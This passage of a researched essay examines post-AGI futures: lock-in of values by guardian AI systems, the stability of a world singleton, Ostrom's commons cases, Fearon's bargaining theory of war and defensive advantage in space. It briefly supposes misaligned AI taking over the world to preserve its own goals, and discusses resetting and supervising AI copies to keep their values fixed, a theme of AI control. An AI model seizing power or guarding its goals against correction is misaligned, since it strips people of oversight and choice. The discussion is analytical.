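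Keeping the AGI's data intact is the easiest part. Suppose there are eleven copies of an instruction, each with a 1 per cent chance of corruption in any year. Once a year, machines compare the copies and restore them all to the majority version. The majority can be wrong only if at least six copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about one in 2.3 billion. Over a million years, the risk is about 0.04 per cent, and a few more copies would make it far smaller.

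This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor could destroy every computer in a building, so the copies must be far apart. Even then, a worldwide catastrophe or someone able to attack them all together could destroy every copy.

An AGI's values could change even if its data were perfectly preserved. To act competently, it must keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with its other ideas, as human values seem to be, new experience might shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently, and have them discuss what the constitution requires. It could frequently reset systems that do routine work. Where a system had to learn a lot, copies that had learned less could supervise it.

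If some argument still unsettled every copy that heard it, the institution could keep its systems away from that argument or halt all philosophy. Even an incoherent set of values might survive if nobody could examine it closely.

How well these checks worked would depend on what the constitution required. A guardian enforcing a ban on certain weapons could misjudge a few borderline cases without doing much harm. One that had to preserve democracy would need to keep deciding what democracy meant as society changed. After ten thousand years, a fresh copy of the guardian might need so much briefing to understand that question that the briefing itself could change its values.

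### Removing the usual causes of change

Finnveden and colleagues list causes that have ended regimes or changed their values in the past, and explain why each might stop operating.

| Cause | Past example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | China's turn towards markets after Mao | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop human ageing |
| Rebellion | Coups that the army led or allowed | Loyal machines replace soldiers and officials |
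| Rivals | The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs | A singleton has no rivals within reach |
| New technology | The printing press and the spread of Protestantism | Invention slows down, or the ruler stays far ahead |

MacAskill illustrates the end of succession by imagining that Stalin uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He says such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues note that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Such a government might therefore be rather unstable. AGI systems that cared only about the constitution would have less reason to fight each other.

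A ruler who didn't need human soldiers or officials could ignore strikes and disobedience, but would still have to prevent sabotage. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning a loyal AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting a computer with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output.

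The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold a decade. At those rates, the cost would fall a thousandfold, to $0.7 trillion a year, in about 12 to 39 years. Less extreme control might be enough for the ruler, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a comparable power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

MacAskill thinks surveillance could become unnecessary if rulers could design the minds of their subjects, because they could create a population that sincerely supported them. Caplan has a similar worry about genetic engineering. He argues on Econlib that parents who controlled their babies' genes would still produce a diverse population, while governments might produce a docile and conformist one.

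New technology is harder to rule out as a threat to a singleton. It could no longer upset the political order at technological maturity, when people have made every major invention. Before then, Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant ruler to be so far ahead that no invention would let a powerless group overtake it. They are less sure about computer security, because a single successful hack in a highly centralised world might do damage everywhere, whereas separate systems might contain it.

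### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler would not need all of these protections at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible, because AGI could arrive within a few years or decades.

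Like any supposedly permanent state, such a government can last for ever only if its risks keep shrinking. Suppose its chance of losing power is 5 per cent in the first stage and halves in each later one. The chance that it never loses power is

(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.0125) × … ≈ 0.90

If the risk instead stays at 5 per cent a stage, the chance of survival tends to zero, but slowly if each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. The table compares both cases with a government that faces a 5 per cent risk every ten years.

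| Years in power | Stages completed | 5% risk every ten years | 5% risk every stage | Risk halves every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 150 | 4 | 46% | 81% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10 | Almost 0% | 60% | 90% |
| 1.3 million | 17 | Almost 0% | 42% | 90% |
| 1.4 trillion | 37 | Almost 0% | 15% | 90% |

So a government could still rule for millions of years with a constant risk per stage, because the risk per year would halve from one stage to the next. To rule for ever, its risk per stage must also fall fast enough that the risks add up to a finite total, as they do when they halve each time. If the risk were 5 per cent in the first stage, then a half, a third and a quarter of that in the next three, and so on, the government would still eventually fall, because the total would grow without limit even as the risk per stage shrank.

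The risk may fall at first. Leaders could learn from failed plots, and Finnveden and colleagues think much of the work of making a regime stable may come at the start, for instance in setting up a system to vet important AI. After that, making the regime more stable might take little extra effort. Leaders might also have a personal motive to begin this work. If AGI compressed many years of upheaval into one, they would need unusually stable institutions just to stay in power and survive for a normal lifetime.

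But longer stages leave more time for rare events, so even a small risk would eventually matter if leaders could not reduce it. Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century. A government that always faced that risk would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to be much more robust than humans are. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people worldwide mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

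MacAskill does not show that the total risk would fall fast enough, and past regimes offer little guidance. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI would let a government eliminate every risk, and an 80 per cent chance that the government would still face a 5 per cent risk each decade. Its chance of surviving a thousand years is then about 20.5 per cent, and 20 of those percentage points come from the possibility that it eliminates every risk. Whether AGI would make this government different from earlier ones therefore matters much more than how long governments have lasted on average.

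### What could still bring it down

Institutions may decay when they have no competitors, which Hanson calls "rot". Rules can accumulate until nobody understands them, and practices can persist after the conditions they suited have gone. Hanson warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

Resetting AI officials would stop them from developing new aims, and a government without rivals could survive a lot of inefficiency. Internal decay is therefore probably a greater danger to a singleton that keeps growing and changing than to one that stagnates. But resets would also bring back any mistakes in the original design. If an AI guardian misunderstood how its power supply worked, for example, every exact copy would misunderstand it too.

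The plan also fails if the founders cannot give the AGI the goal they intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem, but argue that lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of it. The AGI would not need to be much more capable than a person. A dominant institution could ban competing systems and take as long as it wanted to test its own. The AGI's values might not have to match the founders' exactly, since the values of those in charge would also change if power passed through many human generations.

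If the founders failed completely, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI would probably rule the world. Lock-in might still happen, because the AI could have reasons to preserve its own goals.

Factions could form even without outside enemies, as the Palladium essay argued. Caplan also thinks Orwell "grossly underrated" conflict within the ruling party of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Finnveden and colleagues would have one central source interpret the constitution and other AI systems follow its judgment, so that branches did not develop different readings. This would make that source a single point of failure. Several interpreters could share the work and settle their disagreements before announcing a decision, but this would not stop human leaders from fighting over control of the AI.

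Distance also gives groups a chance to break away. Hanson thought a home system could control interstellar settlers only while it was still growing or innovating quickly. A singleton could try to avoid this by staying within a few nearby solar systems and preventing anyone from leaving, but its enforcement would have to be extremely reliable. If one group tried to escape each year with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape within ten thousand years.

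Alternatively, the singleton could settle everything within reach before anyone else did. Each expedition would carry a guardian AGI and a fixed procedure for resolving differences between colonies. Distant colonies might then follow the same values for billions of years, even if they were too far apart to take orders from a common government.

Aliens could match or exceed the singleton's economic and military power. But Finnveden and colleagues cite models suggesting that humanity will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years. Encounters might also eventually become impossible, because in about 150 billion years cosmic expansion will probably have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies permanently out of reach. Aliens are therefore a much better objection to a singleton lasting trillions of years than to one lasting millions.

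Finally, a world dictator could give up power, or reflect carefully and adopt better values. MacAskill accepts both possibilities but thinks careful reflection would be less likely under a dictatorship, because moral progress often depends on open debate and dictators never have to hear an opposing view. People who seek absolute power are also more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

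Even a small chance of a change of heart would matter over a long enough time. An immortal dictator with a 0.1 per cent chance of stepping down each year would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years. MacAskill describes how technology that let people edit their own beliefs and preferences could prevent this. A fanatic might choose to become permanently certain of a religion or loyal to a party, which would shut out later doubts, including doubts about whether the edit had been wise.

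### The survival of regimes and the survival of values

A regime can survive while its values change. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power after Mao's death but abandoned much of his economic programme. A world government could last for a million years and change its aims every century. Its founders might intend this. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. Guardian machines would then prevent coups but let voters change almost anything else.

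Values can also outlive the people and institutions that first promoted them. MacAskill says it matters much more whether values persist than whether a particular regime does. In his example, the American founders put liberal ideas into a constitution, and those ideas have survived in modified form for over 250 years. If the United States built superintelligence first and based AGI-enforced institutions on those ideas, the founders would have influenced the very long-run future without knowing that AI was possible. Independent colonies that all continued to follow one constitution would also preserve its values without a common ruler, and states bound by an AGI-enforced treaty might do the same.

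A fairly short-lived power could therefore have permanent effects, particularly if it eliminated the alternatives. MacAskill recalls the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. It did not return when the popes later lost most of their political power. A world government could similarly eliminate many ways of life at once, or design a generation that had no interest in them, and then collapse after a century. Caplan's 5 per cent excludes that possibility because he counts only governments that last a thousand years.

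## Coordination among many independent powers

A world of independent powers has no permanent ruler to fear, but its members can escape a competitive trap only if they can make agreements and keep them. Much of the evidence on whether people can do this without a ruler comes from studies of pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals.

### Hardin's two remedies

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. Each herdsman keeps the whole value of any animal he adds, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. These incentives, the same as those on the lake of fish farms, lead the herdsmen to keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture.

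Hardin saw two ways to prevent the overuse of shared resources. People could divide a pasture into private plots, but they could not fence the air or the sea, so protecting those required laws or taxes that made it cheaper to behave well than badly. He had no faith in appeals to conscience, because a voluntary tax favours people without one. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected.

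Many readers concluded that commons needed either state control or private ownership. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, rejected both versions of this "only way" argument. One of her objections is that a regulator needs good information. In her example, two herders who respect a meadow's limits get 10 each, and if both overgraze they get 0. A herder who overgrazes alone gets 11 and leaves the other with −1. An official fines overgrazers 2 units, which would stop them if he never made a mistake. But suppose he judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time. A guilty herder then expects to pay 1.4 in fines and an innocent one 0.6:

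| | B respects the limit | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| A respects the limit | 9.4, 9.4 | −1.6, 9.6 |
| A overgrazes | 9.6, −1.6 | −1.4, −1.4 |

Each herder still does better by overgrazing, so both do, and they end up worse off than with no official. If the official is right with probability *q*, overgrazing raises a herder's expected fine by 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*). That increase exceeds the 1 unit gained by overgrazing only when *q* is above 75 per cent.

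Private plots can fail too. If rain falls on one half of the meadow this year and on the other half next year, a herder with only one half will sometimes have no grass.

Ostrom suggested that the herders could instead write their own contract and pay somebody to enforce it. Either could veto bad terms, and the deal would be worthwhile as long as each paid less than 10 for enforcement. Each herder already knows the meadow and sees what the other is doing, so they might not need inspectors. She didn't claim this always works, since the herders might misjudge the meadow or the enforcer might fail to do the job.

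*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes a rough test from neighbouring grasslands in Asia. Mongolia let its herders keep sharing land and moving between seasonal pastures. Russia and China set up state collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided pasture among households. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture became degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and a tenth of the Mongolian. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of ownership from that of settlement, because herds that stay in one place may damage the grass whoever owns it.

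A more careful comparison covered 118 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers had built some from mud, stone and trees, and the government had built the others from concrete and steel. At the far end of the canals, farmers on the farmer-built systems grew crops for the equivalent of 2.4 full seasons, compared with 1.8 on the government systems. The government systems still did worse after researchers allowed for differences in size, slope, farmers' incomes and other sources of water.

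### The fishery at Alanya

One of Ostrom's examples is the town of Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, which had about 100 fishers. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition was raising their costs. Members of a local cooperative, to which half of them belonged, spent more than a decade working out these rules:

1. Each September, the fishers list everyone with a licence, whether or not they belong to the cooperative, and every usable fishing spot. The spots are far enough apart that a net at one doesn't block the fish from reaching the next.
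2. They draw lots for their starting spots.
3. Every day until January, each boat moves one spot east. From January to May, when the fish migrate back, each boat moves one spot west.
4. The fishers endorse the list of spots and leave a copy with the mayor and the local police.

The SES Library case file *Alanya Coastal Fishery* records 37 boats and 34 fishing spots in 1983. If all 37 boats took part, three sat out each day and every boat got every spot once in 37 days. Fishers who drew no spot could rest, mend nets or use longlines until their turn came.

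The rotation makes cheating easy to catch. A crew with a good spot will arrive early and see anyone who has taken it. The other crews will support them, because they want the same support when their own turn comes. According to Ostrom, there were few breaches, and the fishers dealt with them at the coffeehouse. The contract is not legally binding, but according to SES Library it is backed by social sanctions and sometimes threats of violence. This resembled Hardin's mutual coercion, except that the fishers did the coercing themselves.

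Two fishing crews cannot use the same spot on the same day, but they can share its benefits by taking turns. Kaivanto (2018) used game theory to analyse lotteries for fishing sites and found that they can be fair and raise the fishery's expected value.

Alanya is better evidence that people can share a fishery peacefully than that they can preserve its fish. The rules Ostrom lists assign fishing spots but do not limit the total catch. The number of boats fell from 45 in the late 1970s to 37 in 1983, which SES Library attributes to the fishers' own restrictions, but rose to 40 by 1985. The file has no evidence about what happened later. The fishers also had some help from national law, which gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements. This was not enough everywhere in Turkey. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Ostrom's book also describes overfishing at Bodrum and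 in the Bay of Izmir.

Ostrom also ran laboratory experiments with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker. Eight people chose how many tokens to invest in a shared resource. They would earn most by investing 36 in total, but theory predicted that selfish players would invest 64. Groups that could not talk invested even more. Those that could talk did much better, although nothing forced people to keep their promises. When people could fine one another but had not discussed how, they spent so much on fines that they lost much of the benefit. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of fines got about 90 per cent of the best possible return.

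### Which conditions hold between states?

The table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists eight features that Ostrom identified in long-lasting arrangements. Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies, about two-thirds of which supported her list. The version below adds Alanya and the world of states for comparison.

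| Condition | Alanya | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits to the resource and its users | Named spots and listed fishers | Clear for territory, less so for the air or new technology |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Rotation follows the fish | One treaty must suit rich and poor countries |
| Users help to make the rules | Yearly meeting | Yes, but each state can refuse to join |
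| Users, or people answerable to them, do the monitoring | Crews watch their own spots | Easy for some activities and very hard for others |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Social pressure, then exclusion or threats | Possible, but weak against powerful states |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | The coffeehouse | International courts usually need both sides' consent |
| Outside authorities let users organise | Mayor accepts the agreement | No higher authority to object, or to help |
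| Several layers of organisation | Cooperative under national law | Governments can police their own firms, but nobody polices governments |

Ostrom chose to study small cases. Each involved a resource within one country and between 50 and 15,000 users, who relied on it heavily and had little power to harm outsiders. Ostrom and colleagues accept that global problems are harder because there are more parties, with fewer shared interests and customs, and conditions may change before people can learn from experience. Humanity also has nowhere else to go if it ruins a global resource, while villagers who ruin their pasture can sometimes move.

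Hardin wanted a majority to coerce everyone, but a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A government can therefore hold out for special terms, as one owner could in Artir's contract to clean the lake.

### Ozone and nuclear weapons

States have overcome these problems at least once. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. Assadi cites the campaign against CFCs as successful coordination without a world government.

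The problem was unusually suitable for a treaty. A few firms made most of the chemicals, and they found affordable substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries switch. In the fish farm example, this is like making the filter cheaper, fining owners who don't install one, and helping poor owners buy one.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any. Nearly every country joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

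The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though some countries may have gone without them because an ally promised protection. It has not stopped every government that badly wanted a bomb. Competition over a decisive military technology is more like the nuclear case than the phase-out of CFCs, because a country that gives up the technology while its neighbour cheats may lose its independence, not just some money and some ozone.

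### Why rational states go to war

Since war is expensive, two states should both gain by agreeing on its likely result and skipping the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes don't. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth

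0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

to each side, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace when A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Some peaceful split should be better for both sides than war, even if no authority exists to prevent war or each side expects to gain from it. Those conditions therefore aren't enough to explain why states fight. Fearon finds two main reasons why states might fail to agree on such a split.

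One is private information. If each state is sure it will win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. With these costs, agreement is impossible whenever each puts its own chance of victory above 70 per cent. Fully rational states could hold such conflicting estimates only if they had different information. They could try to share it, but each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

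In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at 50 per cent. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed a Japanese boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. Similarly, in July 1914 Germany's foreign secretary dismissed Russian warnings in advance as "some blustering", because he knew Russia had a reason to bluff.

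The other reason is that states may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other's promise of peace without a sheriff to enforce it. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate later.

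The danger depends on how much a state gains by attacking first. The table uses the same $100 and the same costs of war.

| First attacker's chance of winning | Value of attacking first | Splits that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | Each gets at least $30 |
| 60% | $40 | Each gets at least $40 |
| 70% | $50 | Only an equal split |
| 75% | $55 | None |

In the last row, the two would still rather split the money than fight. But each could get $55 by attacking, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. The powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks they are more likely to make other disputes harder to settle by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

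Fearon also traces preventive war to a commitment problem. In an invented example, two states can divide $100 a year for ten years or fight now for the whole $1,000. State A has an even chance of winning this year, so war is worth $480 to it after costs of $20. From next year its chance will be only 10 per cent, so war over the remaining $900 will be worth $70 after the same costs. State B can promise A $50 every year, but after the first year it will have no reason to give A more than about $70 in total. Even if B hands over all of this year's $100, A can count on only about $170, so it attacks, even though each state knows exactly how strong the other is and neither has changed its aims.

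The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. The leading state could promise to share the benefits, but its rivals might soon be unable to enforce that promise.

States might also fail to agree because they cannot divide what they want. Fearon thinks this is rarely the real obstacle, since states could pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are commitment problems. A lottery can settle who gets a throne only if the loser will accept the result even though he could still fight for it.

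### Sharing information without giving away secrets

Assadi suggests that technology could reduce both of Fearon's problems. For example, the United States may want to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack and strike back, but the evidence might help an enemy find them. A zero-knowledge proof can convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours without saying which is which. The friend hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is almost certain that the colours differ but still doesn't know what the colours are.

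Computers can do something similar with data, but the method cannot show that the data are true. A government could give a valid proof about an invented fleet of submarines. The method would also need sensors that both sides trusted, and these can be hard to check. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The software had to look correct but secretly let the host country pass off a fake as a real warhead. The winner, Linus Åkesson, hid the fault by making two parts of the program store numbers differently. His entry shows that reading the code may not be enough, though it doesn't show that honest inspection is impossible.

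A leader's determination to fight is harder to prove than the size of an army. Assadi thinks reliable lie detectors would help, though present methods are apparently not very reliable. But a sincere leader can still lose office or change their mind. Better information could even make a preventive war more likely by showing a declining state how weak it was going to be.

### Making promises binding

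A traditional way to secure a promise is escrow, in which each side leaves something valuable with a third party and forfeits it by cheating. The deposit must be large enough to deter cheating even if inspectors catch only some cheats. If cheating would gain $100 million and has a 50 per cent chance of being detected, the deposit must be more than $200 million. Escrow could support agreements on trade or pollution, but it is of little use if cheating would bring world domination, because no deposit would be large enough and the cheat could probably seize it back.

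Software agents might be able to cooperate without a deposit if they could read each other's code. In the earlier game between foragers and farmers, suppose each side must let a program decide. Both sides choose a program that forages if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and farms otherwise. Both programs then forage, and each side gets 3. If one side secretly substitutes a program that always farms, the other program detects the difference and farms too, so the side that cheated gets 1. This makes cooperation stable in a single game without punishment.

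The basic version is fragile, because two programs meant to cooperate would fail to do so if their wording differed slightly. More flexible programs could respond to what the other would do instead of its wording, but behavior is harder to check. Each side must also know that the code it has read is the code that will run, since a state could show its rival a peaceful program and use a different one to control its missiles.

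Jointly built machines, such as the treaty bots described earlier, avoid part of this difficulty because both sides can watch them being made. But each side would still have to find any fault the other had hidden, as the judges of the 2015 contest would have had to with software for one fairly simple task.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which two countries align all their military and police machines with a treaty. They would need to verify this, and he thinks advances in understanding the inside of AI systems could make that possible, at least in principle. Both countries might want such a treaty to avoid the damage of war or economic conflict. It would solve Fearon's problem because if a government later wanted to break its promise, its own army would not obey.

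It is difficult to verify that a country has declared all its machines. Suppose it declares 100,000 and has tampered with 1 per cent of them. An inspector who tests 500 at random, and never misses a fault, has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the inspection would not detect undeclared machines, and Iraq's secret programme shows how serious that gap can be.

Both sides would also have to get through the period before the treaty took full effect. If one country converted its whole army first, the other could attack with machines it had not yet converted. They could reduce this danger by converting a small part of their forces at a time and checking after each step, so that neither gained much by stopping early. This would take time, which they might not have if one of them was about to pull far ahead.

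## Whether the two futures exhaust the possibilities

If independent powers can make binding agreements, a world ruler may not be the only alternative to runaway competition. Bostrom's 2004 paper seems to rule out any other alternative, since one of its headings is "Only a singleton could control evolution". Whether that claim is true depends on how broadly one defines "singleton".

### The argument and its ambiguity

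Bostrom argues that a power which subsidised minds that still enjoy life would grow more slowly than its rivals, until it became marginal, died out or gave up the subsidy. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could keep the subsidy.

But Bostrom's use of "singleton" covers a self-enforcing moral code, and even a permanent alliance that might win a general war. If every lasting arrangement that stops harmful competition counts as a singleton, the claim that there are only two possible futures is nearly true by definition. The one clear exception is a world of territories that nobody can conquer, because they could avoid harmful competition without coordinating.

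If a singleton, in the narrow sense, requires a supreme ruler, the claim that the two futures exhaust the possibilities could easily be false. The rivals might all agree to pay for the subsidy, so that none falls behind. Or the slower power might fall behind and still keep everything it has.

### Assadi's three exits

Assadi sets out the alternatives as a flowchart with three questions. Will there be a world government? If not, will there be strong multilateral coordination? If not, will defence have a strong advantage over attack? If all three answers are no, he finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future. A world government is a singleton in the narrow sense. Strong coordination is a singleton only in the wide sense, and a world of territories secured by the advantage of defence is not a singleton in either sense.

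An exit makes it possible to choose the future but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. A world government might let a harmful race continue. Even a well-meaning one would need to know a lot about the long-run effects of its choices, and Assadi thinks this knowledge may not exist.

Coordination would be easier if people wanted more similar things, and Assadi considers several ways this might happen. Many political disputes may really be about facts, which better social science could settle. If there are moral truths that reason can discover, people may eventually agree on them as they agree on physics. Even if there are none, people who reflected carefully on their values might reach the same ones, though different methods of reflection might also lead them to different values.

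Wealth could help too, because rich people usually gain less from each extra dollar. As an invented example, let a person's welfare be the logarithm of their income *w*, measured in multiples of subsistence, and let death count as zero. A fight would double the income of anyone who survived it and has a 10 per cent chance of killing them. Fighting pays when

0.9 × ln(2*w*) > ln *w*

which is true only if *w* is below 2⁹, or 512. Richer people would rather keep what they have. But Assadi warns that this attitude to wealth is a fact about present human psychology and may not last. A mind that valued every extra unit of resources equally would take the gamble at any income, and competition might favour such minds.

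### A lower bound on an evolutionary future

If an evolutionary future is inevitable once all three exits have failed, it must be at least as likely as their joint failure. Assadi writes this as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

He gives no figures. With illustrative values, the bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. Three equal factors would each have to be about 0.22 for the bound to fall to 1 per cent. To dismiss the possibility on those terms, someone would need to be about 78 per cent confident in each exit, even after supposing that the earlier ones had failed. Near-certainty about any single exit would also be enough.

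The conditions in the formula matter because the exits are not independent. Leaving coordination aside, suppose that defence is strong in 40 per cent of possible futures, and that a world government forms in 10 per cent of those and in half of the others. The chance of no world government is then 66 per cent. Multiplying that by the 60 per cent chance of weak defence gives about 40 per cent, but the true chance of having both weak defence and no world government is 30 per cent. It is lower because futures without a world government are more likely than average to have strong defence.

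The risk of extinction also lowers the figure, because extinction could happen before competition decided the outcome. Assadi corrects for this by multiplying the figure by the chance of avoiding both extinction and a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI. If that chance were 90 per cent, the figure would fall from 0.21 to about 0.19.

The bound fails if an evolutionary future is not inevitable without the exits. Technology might keep changing too fast for selection to take full effect, competition might happen to lead where people wanted to go, or agents might preserve their values throughout the race. Suppose an evolutionary future has only a 50 per cent chance when all three exits fail. Their joint failure then contributes 0.105, and 0.21 is no longer a floor. The total could still be higher than that, because an exit can open and do no good. If an evolutionary future also had a 20 per cent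 chance when at least one exit was available, the total would be

0.21 × 0.5 + 0.79 × 0.2 ≈ 0.26

An exit may also open too late, after competition has changed what the powerful want, or it may close again, as when a world government breaks up. The factors should therefore refer to exits that open in time and last. Even then, the result is not the probability of a catastrophe, because a future nobody chose could still be good.

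Assadi's argument is more useful for showing what someone must believe to be confident than for producing a number. Of the exits, defensive advantage has had the least attention so far, and it is the one Bostrom's argument handles worst.

### How strong would defence have to be?

The Andaman islanders needed no treaty with mainland farmers while the sea kept them apart. But the islanders did not control that protection, and it ended when other people built better ships. The few islanders who still live by foraging now depend partly on Indian laws that keep outsiders away.

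Fortifications have had a similar history. A 2021 article from the US National Defense University Press explains that defence was dominant for much of the medieval period because castles were costly and difficult to capture. Cannon helped end this dominance, but only once societies had the political and economic systems to produce and maintain them. Rifled muskets later helped shift the advantage back towards defence. A power that relied on defence would therefore need its advantage to survive every later invention and the social changes that made those inventions usable.

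A simple model shows how large the advantage must be. Suppose an attacker must spend more than *D* times as much as the defender to take a territory, and that everyone else might combine against it. A power with a share *s* of all resources is safe if

*D* > (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

A defender with 10 per cent of the world's resources needs a defensive advantage of more than 9 to 1 to hold off everyone else combined. With 1 per cent it needs more than 99 to 1, and with a millionth it needs about a million to 1. Defence therefore protects large powers much more easily than small communities, unless the attackers are busy guarding against one another.

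A rival that keeps growing faster can eventually overcome a fixed defensive advantage. With the growth gap of one percentage point used earlier, a rival that started at the same size would overcome an advantage of 1,000 to 1 in about 690 years. The slower power is permanently safe only if its rival's growth ends before that point or the advantage keeps increasing. For this reason, MacAskill looks for a defensive advantage that lasts up to and through technological maturity in his essay for Forethought.

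### Stars as fortresses

MacAskill thinks widespread space settlement could plausibly create such an advantage. Part of the reason is fuel. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an argument that an invasion fleet must carry the fuel it needs to slow down when it reaches another galaxy. Its owners can use equipment in their home galaxy to launch it, but they cannot count on similar equipment at the destination to stop it.

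Braking from high speed takes a lot of fuel. An ideal rocket whose exhaust leaves at half the speed of light must begin braking with 19 times its final mass to stop from 90 per cent of light speed, and 199 times to stop from 99 per cent. At these speeds, nearly everything the attacker launches is fuel, while the defender already has a whole galaxy's resources there.

A projectile doesn't have to brake, however, so it is easier to wreck a distant settlement than to occupy it. A rival that wanted the resources might gain little by destroying them, but it could threaten to do so unless the inhabitants obeyed. Even a galaxy that was almost impossible to conquer could therefore be blackmailed. Large structures on predictable paths would be especially vulnerable, and spreading them out might make them less productive.

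The expansion of the universe provides a more reliable defence. In tens of billions of years, it will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing sent from one can reach another. It will not separate the stars within a group, so competition could continue there. The separation will also come so late that most of the competition for distant galaxies will probably be over, and it would protect whoever held them by then.

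### Why the first allocation would matter

If nobody can take a settled star system, whoever gets it first can keep it indefinitely. MacAskill describes several ways of allocating systems. Under "finders keepers", the groups that were strongest when settlement began would get most of them. An auction would favour whoever was rich when it was held. Governments might instead agree on a principled procedure, but they could choose a bad principle.

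Suppose a hundred people divide a thousand star systems, and one of them owns half of all wealth. If everyone spends everything in an auction, that person might get about 500 systems, compared with ten under an equal division. Taxes, wars and inheritance could later change such a result on Earth, but between secure star systems, change would depend on trade and gifts, which would start from the same unequal holdings.

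The allocation might happen soon after AI greatly accelerates technological progress. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could launch small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. A strong defensive advantage could therefore free people from competition after the allocation but make competition before it much more intense.

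Patient groups could join the race and pursue their own values once they were secure, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians would. According to the forum post *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, some aims cannot be postponed. Settlers can put off creating happy minds, but if the race itself causes suffering, they cannot prevent that suffering afterwards. Groups with such aims would have to choose between holding back and accepting some of the harm they wanted to prevent.

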